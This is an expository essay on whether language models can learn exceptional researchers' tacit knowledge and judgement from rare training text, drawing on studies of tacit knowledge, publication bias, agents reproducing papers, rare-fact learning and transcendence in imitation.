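Developers can also pay for new material. The 2026 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a marketing writer it calls Katya. After AI took over much of her work, she joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people there were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers, and the company reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025.

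At that scale, who writes the text is a bigger problem than how much they write. 30,000 people writing 200 words an hour for 15 hours a week would produce 120 million tokens a week, and would exceed the total in the laureates' lifetime papers in less than two months.

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page that collects adverts from many platforms, listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. The median advertised pay was $50 an hour, and most roles paid between $35 and $150. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation material. Applicants must be studying for a master's degree or have just finished one, or have a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two or three years' experience. Specialist roles pay more, and AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* advertises $80 to $90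 an hour for a Mercor role designing and reviewing tests based on mineral exploration data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports hourly rates of $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys.

Pay is a poor guide to ability, however. A lawyer's rate partly reflects what clients would pay, and it also depends heavily on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists rates for US roles in law, medicine and finance that range from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

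So the open market mostly reaches the qualified middle of each profession. A leading scientist would probably not apply through a job board. But AI companies also employ excellent researchers, and could get better data by recording their daily work. Outsiders have little way of knowing how much they do this.

AI companies have the money to recruit better people. Paying 1,000 leading scientists $400 an hour for 1,000 hours each would cost $400 million, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have already paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work. If the scientists thought aloud at 3,000 words an hour, each would produce about 4 million tokens, more than twice as many as a laureate's published papers contain. The recordings would also include choices that papers leave out. But 1,000 hours is about half a working year, and many of the best researchers would presumably rather spend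 it on research.

Developers buy ideal answers for models to imitate, but a good deal of what they now buy is lists of criteria for scoring a model's own answers. According to 凤凰网, companies pay professionals to write these criteria because a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis. Such criteria can support reward optimisation in fields that used to lack a usable score, and the model then learns some of the experts' judgement through the reward.

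### How much there is in a young field

AI alignment is a much smaller field than physics or chemistry. There is no exact count of its researchers, but recent informal estimates range from a few hundred to somewhat over a thousand. If there are 1,000, the top 2% is 20 people. If each has written 50 substantial papers and posts averaging 9,600 tokens, together they have produced 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, or one token in every 3.4 million of the larger DeepSeek corpus. At ten documents per person, the whole field would have produced about 100 million tokens. Both figures ignore shared authorship, which is common in computer science. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found an average of 4.6 authors per paper in 2024, up from 2.6 in 2000.

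Alignment has the advantage that its researchers do much of their arguing on public forums, where a reader can follow a proposal, the objections to it and sometimes the author's change of mind. Few chemists leave a similar record. But it is harder to tell who the best alignment researchers are. Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries last, and alignment is too young a field for that.

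Recording these researchers at work would be cheap. At $400 an hour, 1,000 hours from each of the 20 would cost $8 million and produce about 80 million tokens, eight times as much text as they have published. It would also take half a year of work from each of them, and they are the people the field can least spare.

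## What do published papers leave out?

A published paper only has to convince other researchers that a result is right, which takes much less information than teaching them how to get it. Much of what it leaves out is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but haven't put into words, or can't.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone ride.

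In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or haven't realised that it matters.
- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like the cyclist's balance. People struggle to put it into words, though a machine might manage the same task in another way.
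- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding in traffic takes a sense of what other road users expect, which varies from city to city, and Collins thinks that people can acquire it only by taking part.

Some of these gaps matter more to an imitator than others. A lack of somatic knowledge hardly matters in mathematics, but it could be a serious obstacle in a chemistry laboratory. Relational knowledge missing from one paper may appear in another, or in a forum post.

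### Building a laser from a paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electrical discharge through the gas usually collapses into an arc. The laboratory prevented this by using very short pulses and sending the current across the path of the beam instead of along it. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

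Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building TEA lasers spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on.

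Collins found no group that had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, with sources that included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve main transfers of know-how he mapped involved someone moving for a long period. A visit was often not enough, and groups had to go back or phone with more questions. Advice from people who knew all the details but had never built the laser failed both times anyone described trying it.

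In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what visitors learned. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long and its inductance would stop the laser from working. Visitors saw that the capacitor hung from a frame close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of this wire mattered.

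Contact could also show that a stated requirement was unnecessary. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that took this seriously could not make them. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

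Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles gave enough detail to prove it had built the laser, but never enough for others to build one. Scientists elsewhere answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. But often the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

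Collins admits that a new experimental technique was an unusually good case for his argument. A later article about the laser was much more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group still phoned its authors before following it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had come within about six months of the Canadians on a more advanced design, so skilled people could rediscover at least some of the know-how.

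### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a slower case. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. In a crystal with a Q of 10⁸ vibrating 40,000 times a second, a vibration takes about 13 minutes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size (the time in seconds is Q/(πf), where f is the frequency). Physicists at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire, which made it a promising material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 5 × 10⁷.

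The experimenter hangs the crystal from a thread, and the thread drains energy too. The losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(suspension)

If the sapphire crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ but the suspension thread alone would limit it to 5 × 10⁷, the experimenter measures 4.4 × 10⁷ and can't tell from that number whether the sapphire or the thread is limiting the result.

In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying twenty suspensions on a piece of sapphire he had left behind, and measured a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was worse than he had said. They carried on because watching him work had convinced them that his results were real. He came back in the summer of 1999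 with another piece, and after a week they measured a Q above 10⁸.

By then the group had replaced steel piano wire with fine silk thread and shortened the suspension. They had also learned to save time by pumping out less air for trial runs, and to grease the thread by running it behind an ear. The group's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. The group used to accept a low value after a morning of similar readings, but the visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

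The Moscow group had already published some of this. Their book recommended a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touched the crystal, and one diagram showed a very short suspension. But readers could not tell how much fat to use, or that they should take the diagram literally. Collins calls one version of this problem mismatched salience, where the expert and the learner attend to different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention the important one and the learner doesn't think to ask about it. A model trained on the book would have the same problem, since the sentence about pork fat looks no more important than the sentences around it.

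It is less clear that contact was essential. An Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, and Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on the case, calls the significance of such expertise moot. Collins himself thinks papers could supply part of what was missing by reporting how many months and attempts a result took the first time, and how many it takes now.

### What a paper hides by design

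Papers also leave out things that their authors could easily describe. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued that the standard format misrepresents the thinking behind the work, though he did not mean that the facts were false. He complained that authors present their results as if they had collected them with no expectations, and only ask what they mean in the discussion at the end. He said that a hypothesis actually comes first, often as a guess, and determines which experiments the scientist does and which observations count as relevant.

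A paper's abstract usually gives the answer, so a model trained on the paper can predict much of the remaining text without working anything out. The guess that began the project may not appear at all.

Published papers rarely report dead ends. Suppose a strong researcher follows up 20 unexpected readings, drops 19 of them after a day each and publishes a discovery based on the last. A model trained on the paper would have an example of a successful follow-up but none of deciding when to stop, which was most of what the researcher did. Laboratory notebooks record some of these decisions, but few notebooks are public.

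Whole studies also go unpublished. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments run through one American research programme. Researchers had published about 60% of the studies with strong results but only about 20% of those with null results, and they had never written up 65% of the null ones. If strong and null results were equally common, three-quarters of the published studies would report strong results at these rates. A model trained on them would greatly overestimate how often experiments work.

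Published papers can also present a failure as a success. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to the resulting papers. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive outcome, and only three were published in line with the agency's judgment.

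### Do laureates pass something on?

If the best researchers have important tacit knowledge, people who work beside them should have an advantage. Harriet Zuckerman's *Scientific Elite* (1977), the classic evidence, reports that of 92 Nobel laureates who did their prize-winning work in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under older laureates as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Those she interviewed generally valued the standards and ways of thinking they picked up more than the facts they learned.

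The obvious rival explanation is selection. Zuckerman herself emphasised that able students seek out the best laboratories and leading scientists choose the most promising applicants. Laureates can also help their former students with jobs, equipment and nominations for the prize.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to allow for selection using records of about 40,000 scientists. They compared people whose mentors would later win prizes with similar people whose mentors had similar records but did not go on to win. The first group was two to four times as likely to reach achievements such as winning a prize or joining the National Academy of Sciences. Its members did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a technique. The comparison makes selection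 less likely to explain the whole difference, but it can't rule out differences in talent that mentors could see and the records don't show.

### Can an AI agent redo the work?

Machine learning offers a more direct test of whether a paper is enough to reproduce its results, because the whole experiment runs on a computer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and asked them to write all the code and reproduce the results without seeing the original code. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to divide the task into pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in all, and an AI judge marked each one. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it met.

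The best agent in the main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best continued after the first week. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

Current models are clearly much better at this task than the 2025 agents, although the test conditions may have changed. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen listed scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The human figure covers only three papers and a limited time.

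These scores don't show that a paper is enough by itself, because every agent also received an addendum for each paper with clarifications from its authors. Even papers that the conference had chosen for special presentation needed one. The authors' code for almost all of the papers is also online, so newer models may have seen it in training.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce one central number from each of 100 newer papers, from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The best success rate was 41% for papers released with code, data and trained models, 27% for those missing the trained model, and 15% for those where the agent had to write the code from the paper. The four models tested did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini, so stronger models would probably do better.

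The drop from 41% to 15% suggests that code contains information that papers lack, although writing code is also more work than running it. For seven papers, the released files gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper. But missing information can't explain most of the failures, since every agent also failed on most papers when everything was available. The most common mistake was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents also stopped early, using on average only 29% of the available computing time in their failed attempts.

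This looks similar to the Glasgow group's lack of patience, and it may be easy to improve. When Starace and colleagues stopped o1 from ending its attempts early and told it to work step by step, its score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. But the same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%.

In 76 of *RECLAIM*'s 400 cases, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number. Some of those papers may be wrong, or the result may depend on chance or hardware. *RECLAIM* has no human baseline, but people also fail without the code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 and verified at least one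 claim in 51%.

Repeating a result is also easier than finding it, because the paper shows that success is possible. A physicist told Collins that a helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. An agent that scores 93% on *PaperBench* has this advantage over the original researchers on every task.

### Working back from the product to the process

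A model might still learn a good deal about the research process from finished papers. Authors' habits affect what they publish, so a model that predicts papers very well may have to represent those habits, even if nobody describes them.

Suppose careful researchers include a certain check in 60% of their papers and careless ones in 40%. A paper with the check multiplies the odds that its author is careful by 1.5, and a paper without it divides them by 1.5. If the author is careful, the log odds rise on average by 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.08, per paper. At that rate, the odds go from even to 100 to 1 after about 57 papers. A typical science laureate has published about three times that many.

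This works only if the two processes lead to different papers. One researcher may have tried 19 ideas before finding the right one, while another guessed it immediately. If both would write the same paper, the odds between the two processes stay the same however many papers we collect.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much missing know-how an AI agent could recover. Its system, PaperRepro, tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper using three methods, each matched to one of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. It studies the code of related papers for relational knowledge, runs and revises its own code for somatic knowledge, and looks for practices that recur across many implementations for collective knowledge. On 40 papers, its code's performance differed from the official code's by 10% on average, compared with about 35% for the best earlier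 system, which used the same language model.

Removing each kind of help made the results worse. For papers on recommendation systems, the gap grew from 11% to 22% without the analysis of related code, to 37% without the shared practices and to 50% without the trial runs. So other people's work contained much of what a single paper omitted. But the agent gained most from trying things out, which no collection of papers can replace. Code that crashed counted as a gap of 100%, so some of this gain probably came from ordinary debugging rather than anything like an expert's feel for the work.

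Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can't determine from the paper alone but can determine with all three kinds of help. This definition excludes anything the agent still can't determine with that help, so the experiment can't measure how much remains hidden. The experiment also covers only the knowledge needed to carry out a project that someone else has chosen.

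An agent often doesn't need to find the original process to carry out a project. Filed electrodes and banister rail both produced a working laser. In *MirrorCode* (2026), which Salunkhe and colleagues discuss, agents rebuild whole programs by observing only how the originals behave. The new code may be quite different, but the agent can keep comparing its output with the original's. Inference from products is most promising in cases like these, where many examples exist and the agent can easily test its guesses.

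Choosing a project is harder to learn from published papers because they don't list the problems a researcher considered and rejected, although the publication record as a whole may contain some evidence of what researchers collectively found worthwhile. Two people could have published the same ten papers, one by choosing well and the other by starting a hundred projects and abandoning ninety. A model trained only on those papers would have no information about which of the two it was imitating, and the difference would show only when it had to choose an eleventh project.

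## Do language models learn what appears only rarely in their training data?

Exceptional researchers wrote only a tiny share of the text that language models train on, so a model can imitate them only if it learns from rare material. The clearest evidence concerns facts, because one can count how often a fact appears in the training data and then test whether the model can recall it.

### Counting facts

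In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched training data for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 such documents and over 55% of those that had 10,000.

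Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. People who could see the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. The researchers estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

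In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) controlled how often each fact appeared by training small models on invented biographies. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the model stored only a twentieth as much from 100 exposures, and 1,000 exposures produced slightly less stored knowledge than 100 exposures had without the useless text.

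Much larger models now store most of the moderately rare facts that researchers have tested, but they cannot always retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But such models failed on 26–34% of facts when asked ordinary questions about them and made to answer without reasoning first.

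Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. If the same is true of expert knowledge, a model may have learned more from a rare source than its direct answers show.

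Facts with a Wikipedia page are not very rare, though. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the lists from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, the scores roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters should score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on one with a hundred. The formula explains about 60% of the variation.

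The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works in the index. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic. Large models also show gaps in other tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examined obscure facts with more than one documented account. The best open model with over a trillion parameters gave all the accounts 52% of the time, and open models with under 10 billion parameters averaged 5%.

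Language models seem to learn more about a researcher when other people also write about the work. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gave 140 models the names of 345 computer scientists and asked for each person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, the models recognised 7% of people with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. But citations and h-index together explained only about 35% of the variation. The models recognised people known for a popular software tool very well even when those people had few citations, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. The averages include many small models, and recognising a name is much easier than reproducing how that person works.

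### Why a model may ignore a rare pattern

A base model's training minimises its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. If a pattern matters for a fraction f of the tokens, and learning it lowers the average loss on those tokens by g, the average loss over all tokens falls by only f × g.

The papers of science Nobel laureates make up about 0.003% of a large training corpus. If learning some habit of theirs saved 0.1 bits per token in those papers, the average loss would fall by 0.000003 bits. A grammatical regularity that saved 0.001 bits on every second token would reduce the loss by over 150 times as much, so a model with limited capacity should learn the grammar first. But a habit that laureates share with many other researchers would appear in much more of the corpus, so learning it would reduce the average loss by more.

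Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this competition can keep a model from learning almost anything from a rare source. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but answered about 80% of questions about them correctly at 40%. Making the model larger while keeping the share fixed produced a similar jump.

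Longer training did not solve the problem. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each of the 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Using one more bit of capacity to store a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the average loss by f. Using that bit on ordinary web text also helps, but the benefit shrinks as the model grows, in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls with size. The fact becomes worth storing once f is larger than the benefit of using the bit elsewhere:

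threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The estimated α of about 0.28 predicts an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The jump was sharp because all the biographies were equally common and so crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency and cross it at different model sizes, which would produce a gradual improvement like the one Kandpal and colleagues saw.

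The thresholds also look much lower for large models. If the power law held up to a trillion parameters, the threshold would be about 8,000 times lower than for the 410-million-parameter model. One person's biography would then need only about 1,000 tokens in a corpus of 33 trillion. This is a huge extrapolation, and the theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to use its capacity well, which is doubtful for something that appears only a few times in training. But it is consistent with the finding that the largest models store most facts from Wikipedia. For these models, too few exposures may be a bigger obstacle than limited capacity.

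### Why good prediction requires remembering rare cases

There is also a theoretical reason to expect good learners to remember rare examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considers data made up of many groups, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. A few groups are common and most are rare, so a large dataset will contain exactly one example from each of many groups.

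Some of these groups are so rare that they will probably never appear again, so memorising examples of them is useless. Others are just common enough to come up again. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of group it belongs to, so it does best by memorising all such examples. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

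He proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. In his numerical example there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that fails to fit these examples does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible one.

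The argument assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance which groups are common, that it often can't work out the right answer for one group from the others, and that learning one example helps with the rest of its group. The second assumption is the most doubtful for research, because general principles might tell a model how to handle a situation it has never seen. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later theoretical support for Feldman's result but says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

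Feldman also puts no limit on the learner's capacity, whereas Gu and colleagues do. In Feldman's theory, memorising rare cases improves accuracy because there are so many of them in total, so a learner that memorised every other rare group but ignored the best researchers would lose hardly any accuracy.

### Rare skills and rare combinations

Unlike a fact, a method can answer many questions. To test whether methods also have thresholds, Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. The coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million questions. At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could not store all the answers, so it had to learn a method. Accuracy again jumped once the model or the share of mathematical text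 was large enough. So a small model can fail to learn even a simple procedure if the procedure appears too rarely in its training data, though this was a single task and far easier than research.

The implications for exceptional research depend on what makes it exceptional. If it requires a kind of reasoning that ordinary researchers never use, a model has to learn it from a tiny part of the data, and the threshold matters. But exceptional work may instead be an unusual combination of common steps. Suppose a great project requires eight good decisions, and 60% of researchers get each one right, independently of the others. Only 1.7% get all eight right. A model would see plenty of examples of each good decision, so it should learn them fairly easily. A plain imitator would still get all eight right only 1.7% of the time, because it also copies how often people fail.

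Experiments suggest that models can combine skills in ways they have not seen. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned models on short texts that each displayed up to three skills, such as a metaphor or a particular form of argument. The models then became better at writing texts that combined four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning examples. However, GPT-4 had written those examples, and combining literary devices in a few sentences is much easier than combining good decisions over months.

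Older models, at least, have struggled with longer chains of steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Today's models are far better at long calculations, but developers have also trained them with rewards, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

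Li's comparison of facts with reasoning has the same problem. Among open models of a given size, scores on a test of graduate-level science rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while factual recall hardly changed. This suggests that developers can fit more skill, but not many more facts, into the same number of parameters. It doesn't show that the models learned those skills from rare text.

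### Giving rare text more weight

Developers can change the proportions of their training data, most simply by upweighting, which means sampling a source more often than in proportion to its size. For instance, a developer could train a chess model on games by strong players as often as on games by weak ones, even if the dataset contains fewer of them.

Upweighting some data leaves less training for everything else. When Gu and colleagues raised the biographies' share to 30% for the 410-million-parameter model, it still learned almost none of the biographies, and its general performance fell by about 2 percentage points. When they removed half the biographies, the rest appeared twice as often for the same share of training, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. For a small model, it might likewise be better to train on the work of a few excellent researchers than on that of a larger group.

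In one experiment, adding very short summaries to real Wikipedia biographies increased the number of facts the model learned 20-fold. The summaries gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and amounted to 30% of the original length. Research judgement would be much harder to compress in this way.

Another simple remedy is to mark the useful text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data, putting a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. The model learned during training, without being told, that text after the token was worth storing.

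### When repetition becomes rote recall

The number of useful repetitions depends heavily on the stage of training. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as effective as the same amount of new text. It adds that larger models are more likely to overfit a small dataset, that is, to learn its details at the expense of predicting new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model on far too little data for its size. The model predicted new text best after 16 passes, and after 100 passes it did worse than after the first.

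Data can be repeated many more times in fine-tuning than in pre-training, presumably because the model already has most of the language and knowledge it needs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the target data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfit.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions written by other AI models. They held the number of training steps fixed and varied how many different solutions the model saw. The model averaged 17% on three difficult tests of mathematics and science after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and 38% after 128 passes over 400 solutions.

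This seems promising for imitating people who left few demonstrations, but the model may not have learned much new reasoning. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Part of the gain also came from learning to reach a final answer at all, which models did only 24% of the time after one training pass, compared with 89% after 32.

The gains stopped once the model could predict nearly every token in its training examples. More repetition then did little for the 7-billion-parameter model but harmed a smaller one, whose score peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128. Near-perfect prediction of the training examples is therefore a useful signal to stop training. Loss on new text was a poor signal here because it was already rising while the test scores were still improving.

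### Rewriting a small corpus

A developer can have a model rewrite a text instead of repeating the same words. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens, slightly fewer than one laureate's lifetime papers contain. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote 455 million tokens about how pairs and triples of them were related.

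After training on the new text, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the originals without consulting them, up from 39%. The model without this extra training scored 60% when it could look up passages, so training on the new text gave about 80% of the benefit of having the documents. Training on the originals alone lowered the model's accuracy, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than training on the new text.

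In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues let a model choose how to study each document, such as by linking facts or inventing questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 66% of questions about obscure facts, compared with 16% when trained on repeated documents and 26% when trained on paraphrases. Accuracy fell substantially when they added 16 times as many documents, but they recovered it by raising the learning rate and including more ordinary text.

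The method worked less well on questions that required reasoning. On a full set of questions about company finances, the best model trained this way scored 27%, while the original model scored 44% when given the relevant documents.

Rewriting could make exceptional researchers' text much less scarce. Expanding the laureates' 0.9 billion tokens by the same factor as Yang and colleagues would produce about 315 billion tokens, or 1% of a 33-trillion-token corpus. But in Yang and colleagues' mathematical model of the method, rewriting only adds connections that follow from the source, so it would not restore the failed ideas that papers leave out.

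## Does a model trained on many people copy the average, the best or something better?

A model trained on the work of many people can outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define this precisely and show one way it can happen.

Suppose k experts produced the training data. In each situation x, expert i picks an output y with probability fᵢ(y | x), and a reward r(x, y) measures how good that output is. The reward is only a yardstick, and the model never trains on it. If R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test situations, a model f̂ achieves transcendence when

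R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum is over all k experts. The model has to beat the best of its sources, but only on average across the test. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls this level of performance "strong". He calls a model "super-strong" if it does at least as well as a team in which the best person for each question answers it.

If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the output in any situation, plain imitation only matches the experts' average, so it can't beat the best of them. A model trained on three researchers who make the right choice 50%, 60% and 90% of the time would be right 67% of the time.

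### How low temperature takes a vote

After training, a developer can change the sampling temperature τ, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable outputs. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.1, if one output has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the first rises to 98%. As τ approaches zero, the model always chooses the most probable output. Since the model's probabilities are averages over its sources, this is the output those sources produce most often overall.

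Suppose two researchers each choose the right next step 40% of the time. When they go wrong, one always blames the instrument and the other always blames the sample. A model trained equally on both assigns a probability of 40% to the right step and 30% to each mistake, so at low temperature it always chooses the right step. If both researchers blamed the instrument, the model would assign 60% to that mistake and always make it.

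The same method can remove one person's random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who makes random mistakes a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise makes the best choice. A low-temperature model of this expert makes the best choice every time. A model of one excellent researcher could therefore be more reliable than the researcher, but it would keep the researcher's habitual mistakes.

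### What happened in chess

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received each game as a line of text with the moves and the result, but no picture of the board, rules or player ratings.

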